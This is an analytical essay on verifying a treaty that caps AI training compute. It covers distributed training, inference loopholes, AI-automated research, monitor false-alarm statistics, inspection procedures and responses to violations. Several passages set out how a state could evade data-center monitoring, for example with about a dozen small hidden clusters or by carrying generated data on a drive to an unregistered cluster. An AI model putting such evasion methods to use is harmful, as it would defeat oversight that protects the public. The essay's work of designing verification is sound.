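Google has connected data centers rather than volunteers' computers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the method designed to cope with failures. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google used this version to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model performed as well on standard tests as one trained at a single site.

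Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, lost more efficiency by using mostly consumer graphics cards. Their 330 contributing machines could join and leave at any time, and over 40 days they trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. For the same computing power, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. No participant held the whole model. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so the run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Eight H100s would do roughly as much in the same time at the speed assumed for hidden clusters. At that pace, the network would need more than four years to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

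Besides the time it takes on the chips, training separately at different sites for long stretches means the model learns less from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the loss kept growing at that rate, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site.

As of December 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up this decade. Gathering enough chips is harder than connecting them.

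Distributed training is already a problem under a strict cap. The largest of those internet runs used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of MIRI's cap. The network that trained Covenant-72B ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, fast enough to reach the cap in 13 days.

A state could use the same methods with better hardware. A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but about a dozen working together could do it in 100 days, even allowing for the lost efficiency. They would contain about 200 chips, costing about $6 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3,600 clusters with 57,000 chips. Chip accounting has a fair chance of detecting that 57,000 chips are missing, but very little chance of detecting that 200 are.

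The same methods make slow cabling less effective at stopping groups of chips inside a declared site from training together. In the earlier example, sending updates at each of 10,000 steps took more than six years. If the groups exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the 20 exchanges take less than five days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps growing, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

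A training run divided among large declared sites is easier to monitor. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Inspectors could not overlook those sites, but they would have to apply the cap to the sites' combined FLOP rather than to each site separately.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, lists several countermeasures against small hidden clusters. A treaty could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed, or lower the number of chips they may contain. Internet providers could look for suspicious data traffic, although Barnett expects a competent adversary could disguise it. Governments could limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent capacity in large data centers. This last measure looks the most useful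 because it reduces the number of places to search before anyone starts hiding chips.

### When running a model is part of training it

Rules that restrict training but permit inference need a clear line between the two. Reinforcement learning blurs that line because generating the model's attempts at a task is inference, and it takes more chip time than the weight updates that follow.

In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect, the machines doing inference used four times as much compute as those doing training. More than 800 machines helped generate attempts over the internet, and the developers discarded groups of attempts that gave the model nothing to learn from. If a treaty counted only the calculations that change the weights, it would count a fifth of the run's compute. A post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP would allow a project with the same split to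 use 5 × 10²³ FLOP in total.

A treaty could close this gap by counting the attempts too, but inspectors would have to recognize them. Power meters could not distinguish a site that only generates attempts from one that serves customers. Inspectors could instead use network taps to look for frequent deliveries of new weights. The machines in a reinforcement learning run need these constantly because they use a copy of the model only a few updates old, while a model serving customers can run unchanged for weeks. Recomputation could also expose the run, because the changed model's answers would not match those produced by the weights the operator had declared.

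Neither method would reveal a developer who generates training data with an unchanged, permitted model, because the operator would be doing exactly the work it declared. A site with 10,000 chips could generate a trillion tokens in a day and a half at the rate in the cabling example. That is about four terabytes of text, which fits on one hard drive. Someone could take the drive to an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s and train a model with 10 billion weights on the text in about six weeks.

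Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of the original model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. But distillation mainly spreads existing capabilities. Ho points out that it does not let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same compute, so it threatens a ban on dangerous capabilities more than a limit on the frontier.

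Models can also improve without further training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and usually does better on hard problems when it can write more of them, which takes more computation. The first reasoning models, which developers had trained to use this extra computation, gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

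Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a lot of compute to answer, it may need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. The extra compute also has to be spent again on every new problem, whereas the benefits of training last. But inspectors at that cluster would need a rule about how much compute a single task may use, and a limit on training compute does not provide one.

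### AI systems doing AI research

Monitoring could also miss research done by AI systems. They could look for better algorithms, better data and better ways to distribute training, while using chips only for permitted inference and small experiments. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete 2,600 experiments of 10²² FLOP in a month. The draft treaty does not require states to report smaller runs than these.

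Evidence from 2026 suggests that the effect is real but its size is uncertain. Amodei's account of AI progress since the summer and METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic both support this. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a very large piece of work on about 2 percent of working days in spring 2025 and 8 percent a year later. This measures only programming, which is one part of research.

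Even a doubling of the pace of algorithmic progress would matter for a treaty. If efficiency improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, developers could get the same results after one year with a ninth of the compute, and a fixed compute cap would weaken as much in one year as it otherwise would in two.

The larger worry is that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes this with two quantities: λ, which measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, and β, which measures how much harder further improvements become. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Suppose that the first doubling of training efficiency takes 4.5 months, and compare how long a 32-fold gain, or five doublings, would take:

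| Each doubling takes | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 20 percent less time than the one before | 15 months |
| The same time | 22.5 months |
| 20 percent more time than the one before | 33 months |

After a 32-fold gain, a developer who stayed under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a run that today takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of the balance between λ and β fall on both sides of the threshold, so they do not show whether progress would accelerate.

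There are two main reasons to expect a smaller effect. A million AI researchers can't do a million times as much as one, because someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that this could hold back progress even after AI had taken over all the research. The researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Under a treaty, nobody could legally test them at large scale.

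AI-led research would be less dangerous under a strict cap than it is today, when companies can test any idea at full scale. A cap protects less against improvements that don't need a large test, such as better training data or ways to get more out of an existing model. In February 2026, Ho leaned against a runaway acceleration but still gave about a 15 percent chance to efficiency improving 100,000-fold in a year, a risk that a treaty meant to last for decades has to account for.

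### What could the rules do about it?

Parties could lower the cap over time, limit the total number of chips, restrict how companies use their own models, or restrict research. Data center monitoring would be most useful for the first two.

| Remedy | What data center monitoring could verify | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A cap that falls over time | Whether declared runs stay below the new cap | Runs on small hidden clusters |
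| A cap on total chips | The number of chips at declared sites | Hidden chips, and better use of the declared ones |
| Limits on internal use of models | The total amount of inference | Who is using the model, and what for |
| Restrictions on research | Unapproved methods in declared training runs | New ideas, and experiments too small to report |

**Caps that fall over time.** MIRI's draft allows the parties to change its thresholds after the agreement takes effect, but it would be hard to decide how far to lower them. Over two years, the parties would have to cut the cap to a quarter of its original level at the low end of Ho's range, and to 1/2,500 of it at the high end. A fixed schedule could also fail suddenly if a single advance greatly reduced the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced it 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary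 progress. The parties could instead test models trained just below the cap each year and lower the cap when the models improve too much, but inspectors would then need access to the models.

Each reduction also makes the cap harder to verify. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a verifier had to check 74 records for a 95 percent chance of catching a banned run. That number would rise to about 2,000 after three years of threefold reductions, or about 75,000 after three years of tenfold reductions. Recomputing that many is still feasible, but searching for unregistered clusters is not, because at tenfold a year their size limit would fall from 16 chips to fewer than two after the first year. Barnett concludes that compute-based rules would become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

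A cap on total chips would restrict training, inference and experiments alike, so inspectors would only have to count chips, not work out how they are used. They can count fairly well at declared sites and chip factories. But the same chips can do more work every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of a given capability to about a third each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise finds that, once better hardware is taken into account, efficiency in running models has improved about as fast as in pre-training. If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed stock of chips could run nine times as many AI researchers of today's quality after two years.

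A treaty cap that counts chips only by their FLOP per second could miss growth in the number of AI agents they can run. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity at 8-bit precision grew only 2.6-fold. A company could stay under the cap and still run many more agents by replacing old chips with new ones that are better at inference.

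**Limits on companies' own use of models.** The AI Frontiers essay suggests that inspectors monitor how much compute a company uses for internal inference, limit how long AI agents may work on their own, and prevent AI systems from starting training runs. These rules come closest to addressing the main worry of 2026, but violations would be nearly invisible from outside the company. A monitor could compare the answers leaving a data center with the chip time used for inference, and count any unexplained time as internal use. Reasoning models make this comparison unreliable because much of what they write never leaves the site, even when they are serving customers. A company could also route its own researchers' requests through an outside customer. Inspectors would therefore need the company's logs and access to its staff.

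**Restrictions on research.** Barnett thinks that holding back AI for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. A published method can't be withdrawn, so a restriction protects a compute cap only if it takes effect before the method is published. Data center inspectors can check declared runs for unapproved methods, including new ways of preparing data. To detect research outside those runs, they would depend on interviews with researchers, who might move to an uncooperative country or work in a secret state program. Because few people can advance the field, other governments might notice if leading researchers disappeared from public life.

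Once AI systems can do the research, the number of human experts matters much less. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. At the rate in the cabling example, 16 H100s could support about 250 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens per second. The agents would have little computing power left for experiments, but data center inspectors would not see them. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

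Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. If Amodei is right about what has happened since the summer, models that do part of this work already exist. An agreement signed now would need limits on inference from the start. MIRI's draft left out such limits because they would be much more intrusive.

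## How would an alarm become a finding of violation?

An alarm from a data center monitor would start an investigation but would not prove a violation, because it shows only that some chips are behaving differently from what their operator declared. If inspectors watched every chip separately, they would face far more false alarms than they could follow up. Pooling the signals could cut false alarms to a few dozen a year, but small hidden runs would then go undetected, and large ones could finish before inspectors arrived. If the suspect were the United States or China, no joint body could overrule it, so each government would have to judge the evidence for itself.

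### The steps from declaration to response

MIRI's draft treaty contains a detailed procedure for deciding whether an alarm reflects a violation. Scher and colleagues modeled it largely on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose the United States has declared that a site with 100,000 H100s runs only inference, and a monitor signals that some of the chips are doing something else.

| Step | Time limit in the draft | Who decides | What could block it |
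|---|---|---|---|
| First declaration | 120 days | Each state, about its own chips | Disputes over which chips and sites count |
| Alarm | None | The technical body, and the United States and China separately | Doubts about the instrument |
| Request for explanation | Acknowledgment in 36 hours, answer in 5 days | Any member state | A vague answer, or a claim of secrecy |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of the decision | The Executive Council, by consensus | A veto by the suspected state |
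| Judgment | None | The Executive Council, by consensus | The same veto |
| Response | None | The Council, or a state acting alone | The veto, the cost, or fear of retaliation |

Other treaties and proposals divide these jobs differently. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the two states checked and judged each other directly. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches a joint commission, with a secretariat run by both participating countries that would compare operators' records with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a standing international agency that inspects civilian nuclear material, but as Baker and colleagues note, it mainly refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. MIRI's draft combines all three arrangements.

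The declaration comes first because the alarm can't be interpreted without it. A declaration can also reveal a violation directly. Baker and colleagues give the example of a company that openly declares a deployment and hopes nobody notices that the required approval is missing.

### Eleven thousand false alarms an hour

In the single-chip test of a signature check, Kimpson recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If inspectors watched each of the 100,000 chips separately and the rate stayed the same, they would get

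100,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 11,400 false alarms per hour

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, but the site would produce 20 false alarms in about six seconds.

A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. Standard statistics for rare events give a 95 percent range of roughly 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour for the whole site. Even the low end is about 7,000 a day. Real violations would be hard to notice, because if 100 chips began a forbidden run and all of them raised an alarm within the hour, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

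To bring the site down to 20 false alarms a year, the monitor could raise no more than one per 44 million chip-hours. Nobody could demonstrate that rate on a single chip, because the test would take 5,000 years.

The verifier can do much better by looking at many chips together, because a large training run uses many at once. At Kimpson's rate, an innocent site would produce about 190 alarms a minute. If the errors on different chips are independent, the count would exceed 260 by chance only about once in three years, so the verifier could react only when it does. If 100 chips started training in the same minute, the count would exceed 260 about 95 percent of the time.

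However, smaller runs would usually go undetected. Fifty chips would seldom push the count over the limit, yet they could reach MIRI's post-training cap in 23 days. An operator could also start the chips one at a time, so the verifier would have to count both new alarms and the chips in alarm at any moment.

Counting alarms assumes that false alarms are independent, so it removes random errors but not errors with a common cause. For example, a software update or a new model could change the power use of thousands of chips at once, and they might all trigger alarms, just as they would if a forbidden run had started.

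A single meter for the whole building pools the signals physically. In their simulations of such a meter, Kimpson and colleagues also pooled the evidence over time. They divided the day into five-minute recordings and compared each one with 5,000 simulated recordings from innocent sites. If p is the share of innocent recordings that look at least as suspicious, then

evidence from one recording = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

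The test multiplies the recordings' values and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording more suspicious than 99 percent of innocent ones has a value of 5, so five of them in a row would raise an alarm after 25 minutes. An ordinary recording has a value below 1, which lowers the product. If the recordings are independent, the chance of a false alarm at an innocent site stays below one in a thousand, however long the test runs. In simulations, three of 2,000 innocent days produced a false alarm.

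The product shrinks while nothing happens, and after a quiet month it would be so small that a new training run would take a long time to show up. The verifier would therefore have to restart the test regularly. With daily restarts at 100 buildings, a rate of one in a thousand means about 37 false alarms a year, which a permanent staff could investigate.

Sampling is a third way to reduce the work. If inspectors put probes on a random 1 percent of the chips instead of all of them, false and genuine alarms both fall by 99 percent, so the share of alarms worth investigating stays the same.

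| Method at a site with 100,000 chips | False alarms | What the verifier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Watch every chip separately | 11,400 an hour | Nothing in sensitivity, but nobody could follow up the alarms |
| Watch a random 1 percent | 114 an hour | A run on 100 chips has a 37 percent chance of avoiding every watched chip |
| React only above 260 alarms a minute | About one in three years, if errors are independent | Most runs on fewer than about 70 chips |
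| One building meter, with the test restarted daily | About one in three years | Small runs, and some disguised ones |

The building-meter simulations did not cover small hidden runs. A treaty with MIRI's low cap would therefore also need sensors on small groups of chips, and a way to dismiss most of the sensors' alarms with little effort.

### Asking for an explanation

The easiest response to an alarm is to ask for an explanation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors must investigate but which does not mean that the state has broken the rules. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. An alarm also does not show that anyone trained a model. In Kimpson's experiments, the check also flagged a run that calculated updates to a model but discarded them all.

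The verifier could test some explanations quickly. If the operator blames a new kind of inference job, inspectors could ask to watch the job run again on the same chip. If the alarm goes off again, the reference recordings were probably incomplete. If it doesn't, the chip may have been doing something else the first time, although a random error is still possible.

For a building meter, Kimpson and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from gravitational-wave research. Researchers in that field list the frequencies of noise from their own instruments and discard signals that match. A verifier could keep a similar list for each data center, covering the cycles of its power equipment and batch jobs. But an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to cycle at a listed frequency.

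Explanations about total energy use are harder to check. If the operator says the declared work used more power than usual, the verifier would have to repeat the work, because Kimpson and colleagues could conclude little from power records alone.

The draft allows five days for an answer, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and Scher and colleagues say that even this may be too long. An operator could use the time to delete files and prepare its staff, so the first request should be to preserve the evidence, including logs, saved models and the data behind the fingerprints that the verifier already holds. If the operator later can't produce data that match a fingerprint, inspectors have a clear discrepancy to investigate.

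Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually if the answer is unsatisfactory. The verifier could carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive monitoring of the suspicious part of the site, ask for a temporary pause, and finally impose partial penalties.

The United States and China may soon have a channel for the first question. At a September 2026 summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI scheduled for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Neither side described the channel as a way to check compliance, but a government worried about a strange signal would at least know whom to contact.

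### How many inspections are enough?

If questions don't resolve the alarm, someone has to visit the data center. Visits take a lot of labor, so an agreement has to limit how many are allowed. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a number of inspections in 1963, while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

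Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could live with, and that neither came from a seismologist. Each inspection was also a chance to spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

The value of an inspection quota depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose that one of 100 ambiguous events in a year is a secret test, and that inspectors pick events at random. Seven inspections would have a 7 percent chance of reaching the test, and three would have a 3 percent chance. Better instruments that cut the ambiguous events to ten would have helped far more than four extra visits, because three inspections would then have had a 30 percent chance. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise spend years arguing about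 MIRI's figure of 20 inspections when the quality of the alarms matters more.

On-site inspections can reveal less about past computations than about nuclear tests, which test bans prohibit. An underground explosion leaves radioactive material in the ground, but computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. Inspectors who reach a data center a week after a suspicious signal will find the same chips doing permitted work, and can learn what happened only from records made at the time.

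The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a stronger right of entry than MIRI's draft does. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the convention's Executive Council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft, an inspection goes ahead only if the United States and China both agree, even when one of them is the country under suspicion. The inspected country must also approve the members of the team. The procedure could therefore work against other countries, but the United States and China could each block any inspection on their own territory.

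Negotiators could fix this by adopting the convention's rule, though the Council would then need members besides the two rivals. Even a strong right to request inspections can go unused, as no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accusation damages relations, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

Challenge inspections would be most useful for finding undeclared data centers. Once the Council has called for an inspection, the draft lets officials watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. A state could hardly remove 1,250 servers in 24 hours under those conditions. Wiping the drives takes much less time, so an inspection would be a poor way to learn what the chips at a declared site had computed.

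### Could inspectors stop a run in time?

IAEA inspectors try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They aim to detect it within a time based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

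A slowdown agreement could set its goals the same way. The quantity would be the training cap, and the deadline would be the time a given site would need to reach it. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the deadline would be 117 days for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP but less than three hours for MIRI's cap of 10²⁴.

The draft's procedure takes at least six days, five for an explanation and one for access, plus the time the Council needs to decide. In six days, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete five banned runs, and one with 100,000 could complete 51. Under the higher cap, more than three months would remain after those six days to stop a banned run.

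An alarm within an hour achieves little if the rules then give the operator five days to reply. In the building-meter simulations, the test caught 68 percent of runs with a moderately effective disguise within an hour and all of them within six hours. For the best disguise, it caught 44 percent within an hour.

Nuclear deadlines are also better justified. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as today, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse add that inspectors can use a state's uranium stock and enrichment plants to estimate how long it would need to build a bomb. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because the link between training compute and dangerous capabilities is poorly understood. Inspectors who met a deadline based on FLOP could enforce the cap, but they might still be too late to prevent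 a disaster.

One way to save time is to have inspectors already at the site. For 13 years, the INF Treaty allowed each side to station inspectors outside a factory where the other had made missiles. They could weigh vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. This worked because a missile is large and has to leave through the gate.

Guards at the gate of a data center would be good at noticing servers being moved in or out, but they would learn almost nothing about the computations running inside. A trained model can leave on a drive or over a network cable, and forbidden training can be completed without anything leaving the site. Resident inspectors would therefore need to work inside the data center, where they can read the monitoring instruments directly, and have the authority to order a pause when an alarm goes off.

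MIRI's draft allows the technical body to pause a declared training run that shows worrying capabilities. Extending this power to unexplained alarms would be the most practical answer to the time problem. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a six-hour pause at a site with 100,000 of them would cost $1.2 million, which is tolerable once in three years but not several times a day. Automatic pauses are therefore realistic only if pooling has removed nearly all the false alarms. Customers with urgent needs, such as hospitals, would also need backup capacity elsewhere.

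### Who could declare a violation?

Suppose the operators of the American site have no good explanation for the alarm. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council determines whether there was a violation. It decides by consensus, so it could find a violation only if the United States agreed. Referring the case to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, would not help, because the United States and China both have a veto there. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking whatever action it considers necessary for its own security. In a dispute between the two main parties, the two governments would in practice judge for themselves whether there had been a violation.

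The formal procedure would still be useful because it would produce a shared record of what the instruments measured, what the inspectors asked and how the suspected state replied. Allies and neutral countries could read that record before deciding whether to join sanctions.

The rules can also reduce the need for a finding of violation. If the technical body can't establish that a site's chips are doing permitted work, the draft requires the operator to switch them off, without the verifier having to prove that anyone trained a forbidden model. Refusing access, breaking a seal or failing to produce a record could also count as a breach in itself. These breaches are much easier to prove than a hidden training run, so most findings would probably concern them. The drawback is that a state could lose the use of expensive chips because of a technical fault or an overcautious inspector.

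Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. This would be especially valuable for small violations. Baker and colleagues warn that verification based on random samples may not distinguish a minor breach from statistical noise. A developer who exceeds a cap by 5 percent may also have made an honest error in estimating FLOP. Without an agreed response, a state might overreact to the first such case or ignore it.

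The finding also has to identify who is responsible. The cloud company that owns the chips, the customer who rented them and the government of the country could each be responsible, and Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to tell them apart. A cloud company can usually notice a violation on its own chips before foreign inspectors do, as can a government on its own territory. If either reports the violation promptly, suspicion falls on the party it reported, but if it stays silent, it may be complicit. MIRI's draft includes such a duty for states, which must halt and report any banned run they discover.

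### What could the other side do?

Turning an alarm into a finding of violation has received less attention than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly end their analysis once a violation is detected, and leave open what response would deter one. The main options differ in how quickly they work and how well they suit a conflict between the United States and China.

The simplest response is to resume development. A state can do this alone and at once, so the threat is credible. It also protects a state that fears falling behind. But it ends the slowdown and leaves the cheater with whatever lead it has gained. A state that wants to leave anyway could also use a doubtful alarm as an excuse. A limited version would be better, such as restarting one suspended project until the other side allows an inspection.

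Leaving the treaty formally would be much harder. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable all its registered clusters. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to comply. After withdrawing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and the resulting sanctions did not stop its program.

Sanctions would also be slow and costly between two economies that depend on each other. The September summit extended the two countries' trade truce by only two months, according to Wu. The United States can hurt China badly by restricting chips, and China can hurt the United States badly by restricting rare earths, which many industries need, as it showed in 2025. If an agreement relied on these threats, any unrelated trade dispute could weaken it, because a country might already have used up its sanctions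 on something else.

Cutting off the supply of chips has the advantage of directly targeting AI development. It would work best against countries that make no advanced chips. China makes some of its own, and existing chips would keep running in any country. Cutting off rented capacity would have the quickest effect. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right that more than a third of China's compute is abroad, willing host countries could take away a large share within days. No comparable measure is available against the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

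Scher and colleagues mention more drastic ways to balance the two sides. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently shut off the other's chips. They could also put new chips under jointly controlled licences, or place important data centers in third countries that could seize them. These measures would make cheating less attractive, but they would also let a rival disable much of a country's economy, perhaps by mistake or after a hack.

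As a last resort, the draft allows states to use force through "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centers. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop when the danger is over. The state that acts must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

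A threat to destroy forbidden AI projects is meant to deter states from starting them, so that nobody has to carry it out. A state has no reason to start a project if it expects a rival to destroy the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks and others call this mutual assured AI malfunction. MIRI's draft agreement would support this deterrence by concentrating chips in registered places, where they are easier to watch and disable.

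Iran is a weak precedent for a conflict between the United States and China, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The draft asks states not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a nuclear power whose data centers had been attacked would be unlikely to comply. Covert sabotage is more plausible, since it can delay a project without a public confrontation. But it could also damage the monitoring equipment, leaving both sides less able to see what is happening.

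Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse object to relying on deterrence at all. They argue that if a forbidden AI could cause a catastrophe, a penalty afterward would be worthless, so they want chips that block forbidden work. This is a good argument for developing such chips, but none exist yet, so an agreement in the near future would have to rely on pauses, penalties and threats.

### Acting on a mistake

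If violations are rare, most alarms can be false even when the test is good. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is cheating in a given year, and the monitoring system flags 90 percent of cheaters and 10 percent of honest states. After one alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is 32 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same quality raises it to 81 percent, and a third to 97 percent.

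This calculation works only if the sources are independent. A power meter, a network tap and an informant could all raise a false alarm for the same reason, such as a company starting an unusual but legal project. A hacker or a third country that wanted to wreck the agreement could also tamper with a sensor to fake an alarm, and a government looking for an excuse to leave could exaggerate what its spies had found. That government might refuse to show the evidence in order to protect its sources, which would leave the accused state with nothing specific to answer.

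How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. In a simple model, acting makes sense only if the probability of a real violation is greater than

harm of a mistaken response ÷ (harm of a mistaken response + harm of ignoring a real violation)

A government should be at least 90 percent sure of a violation before responding if a mistaken response would do nine times as much harm as ignoring a real violation, but only 10 percent sure if the harms are reversed. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone could therefore justify an attack on weak evidence, while one that considers the danger exaggerated would see the same attack as aggression. Better sensors would narrow this disagreement but not remove it, which is why Daley treats the three and seven inspections proposed in 1963 as political numbers.

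The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how badly such a judgment can go wrong. The United States and its allies justified the war largely with claims about weapons of mass destruction, but afterward found no active weapons programs. UN inspectors had worked in Iraq until shortly before the invasion and had asked for more time.

AI may allow less time, especially under a low cap, which makes reversible measures more important. An operator can restart paused chips within hours and claim compensation, and a government can lift sanctions. MIRI's draft also has the Executive Council review every use of force, but the review may come only after the attack. The attacking country may be one of the two members whose consent the Council needs to condemn the attack.

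## Would the United States and China let each other in?

By early December 2026, neither government had publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centers. Both have accepted foreign inspectors before, for example at chemical plants, so a refusal isn't inevitable. But a data center holds more secrets than a chemical plant, and the United States is trying to keep China from getting the chips that China would have to declare under a treaty.

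### What the host would risk

**Model weights and trade secrets.** An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the result of the training run. For a run of Grok 4's size, the computing alone would cost roughly $700 million at $2 per H100-hour. Network taps and sealed facilities could protect the weights, but they can't stop an engineer from revealing a method in an interview with inspectors.

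The two countries already accuse each other's companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September, three US agencies said that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models this way, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied on September 9 that the accusations were groundless and that American companies distill Chinese models too, as People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. A government that objects to a rival learning from its companies' models in this way will be reluctant to show that rival the training code.

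The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute. Some secret military and intelligence work may therefore run in or near buildings that look purely commercial. Even measurements that don't reveal what the chips are computing could be sensitive. If a military customer's chips become much busier on certain nights, a rival monitoring their power use may infer that an operation is coming.

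Hospitals, banks and foreign governments rent computing from the companies that run AI data centers, and none of them has agreed to let a rival state's inspectors see its records. Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Treaty inspectors would probably need similar approval or a new exception.

Inspections would show a rival where to strike or hack a data center. The locations of most large data centers are already known, and Epoch AI publishes many of them. Inspectors would learn more useful details, such as which electrical transformer the whole site depends on, how the internal network is laid out and which hall trains the best models. MIRI's draft treaty allows sabotage and even bombing as a last resort, so a state that opened its sites would be helping its rival plan such an attack.

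The fear of spying has a basis in history. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

China has another reason for caution. Outsiders can only roughly estimate its total compute, and a full declaration would give them an exact number. The weaker side in a competition often benefits from this uncertainty, because its rival has to prepare for the highest estimate. China has long refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

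### Military data centers

Military sites are the hardest case because a state has the strongest reasons for secrecy there and can most easily hide a forbidden project. Guards, closed roads and staff sworn to silence are normal at a military base, so an inspector could not infer from them whether the computers inside were being used to plan supply routes or train a banned model.

A small exemption could be enough to defeat the agreement. The United States has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. If it kept 1 percent of them at exempt military sites, those 140,000 could repeat Grok 4's training in a little over three months, or reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in two hours.

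Negotiators have three main options, which they could also combine.

| Option | What the military keeps secret | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt military sites | Everything | The state moves forbidden training there |
| Separate military work and limit its chips | What the chips calculate | Even a small site can break a low cap |
| Inspect under special rules | Whatever the rules let the host cover or switch off | Inspectors may miss the evidence they came for |

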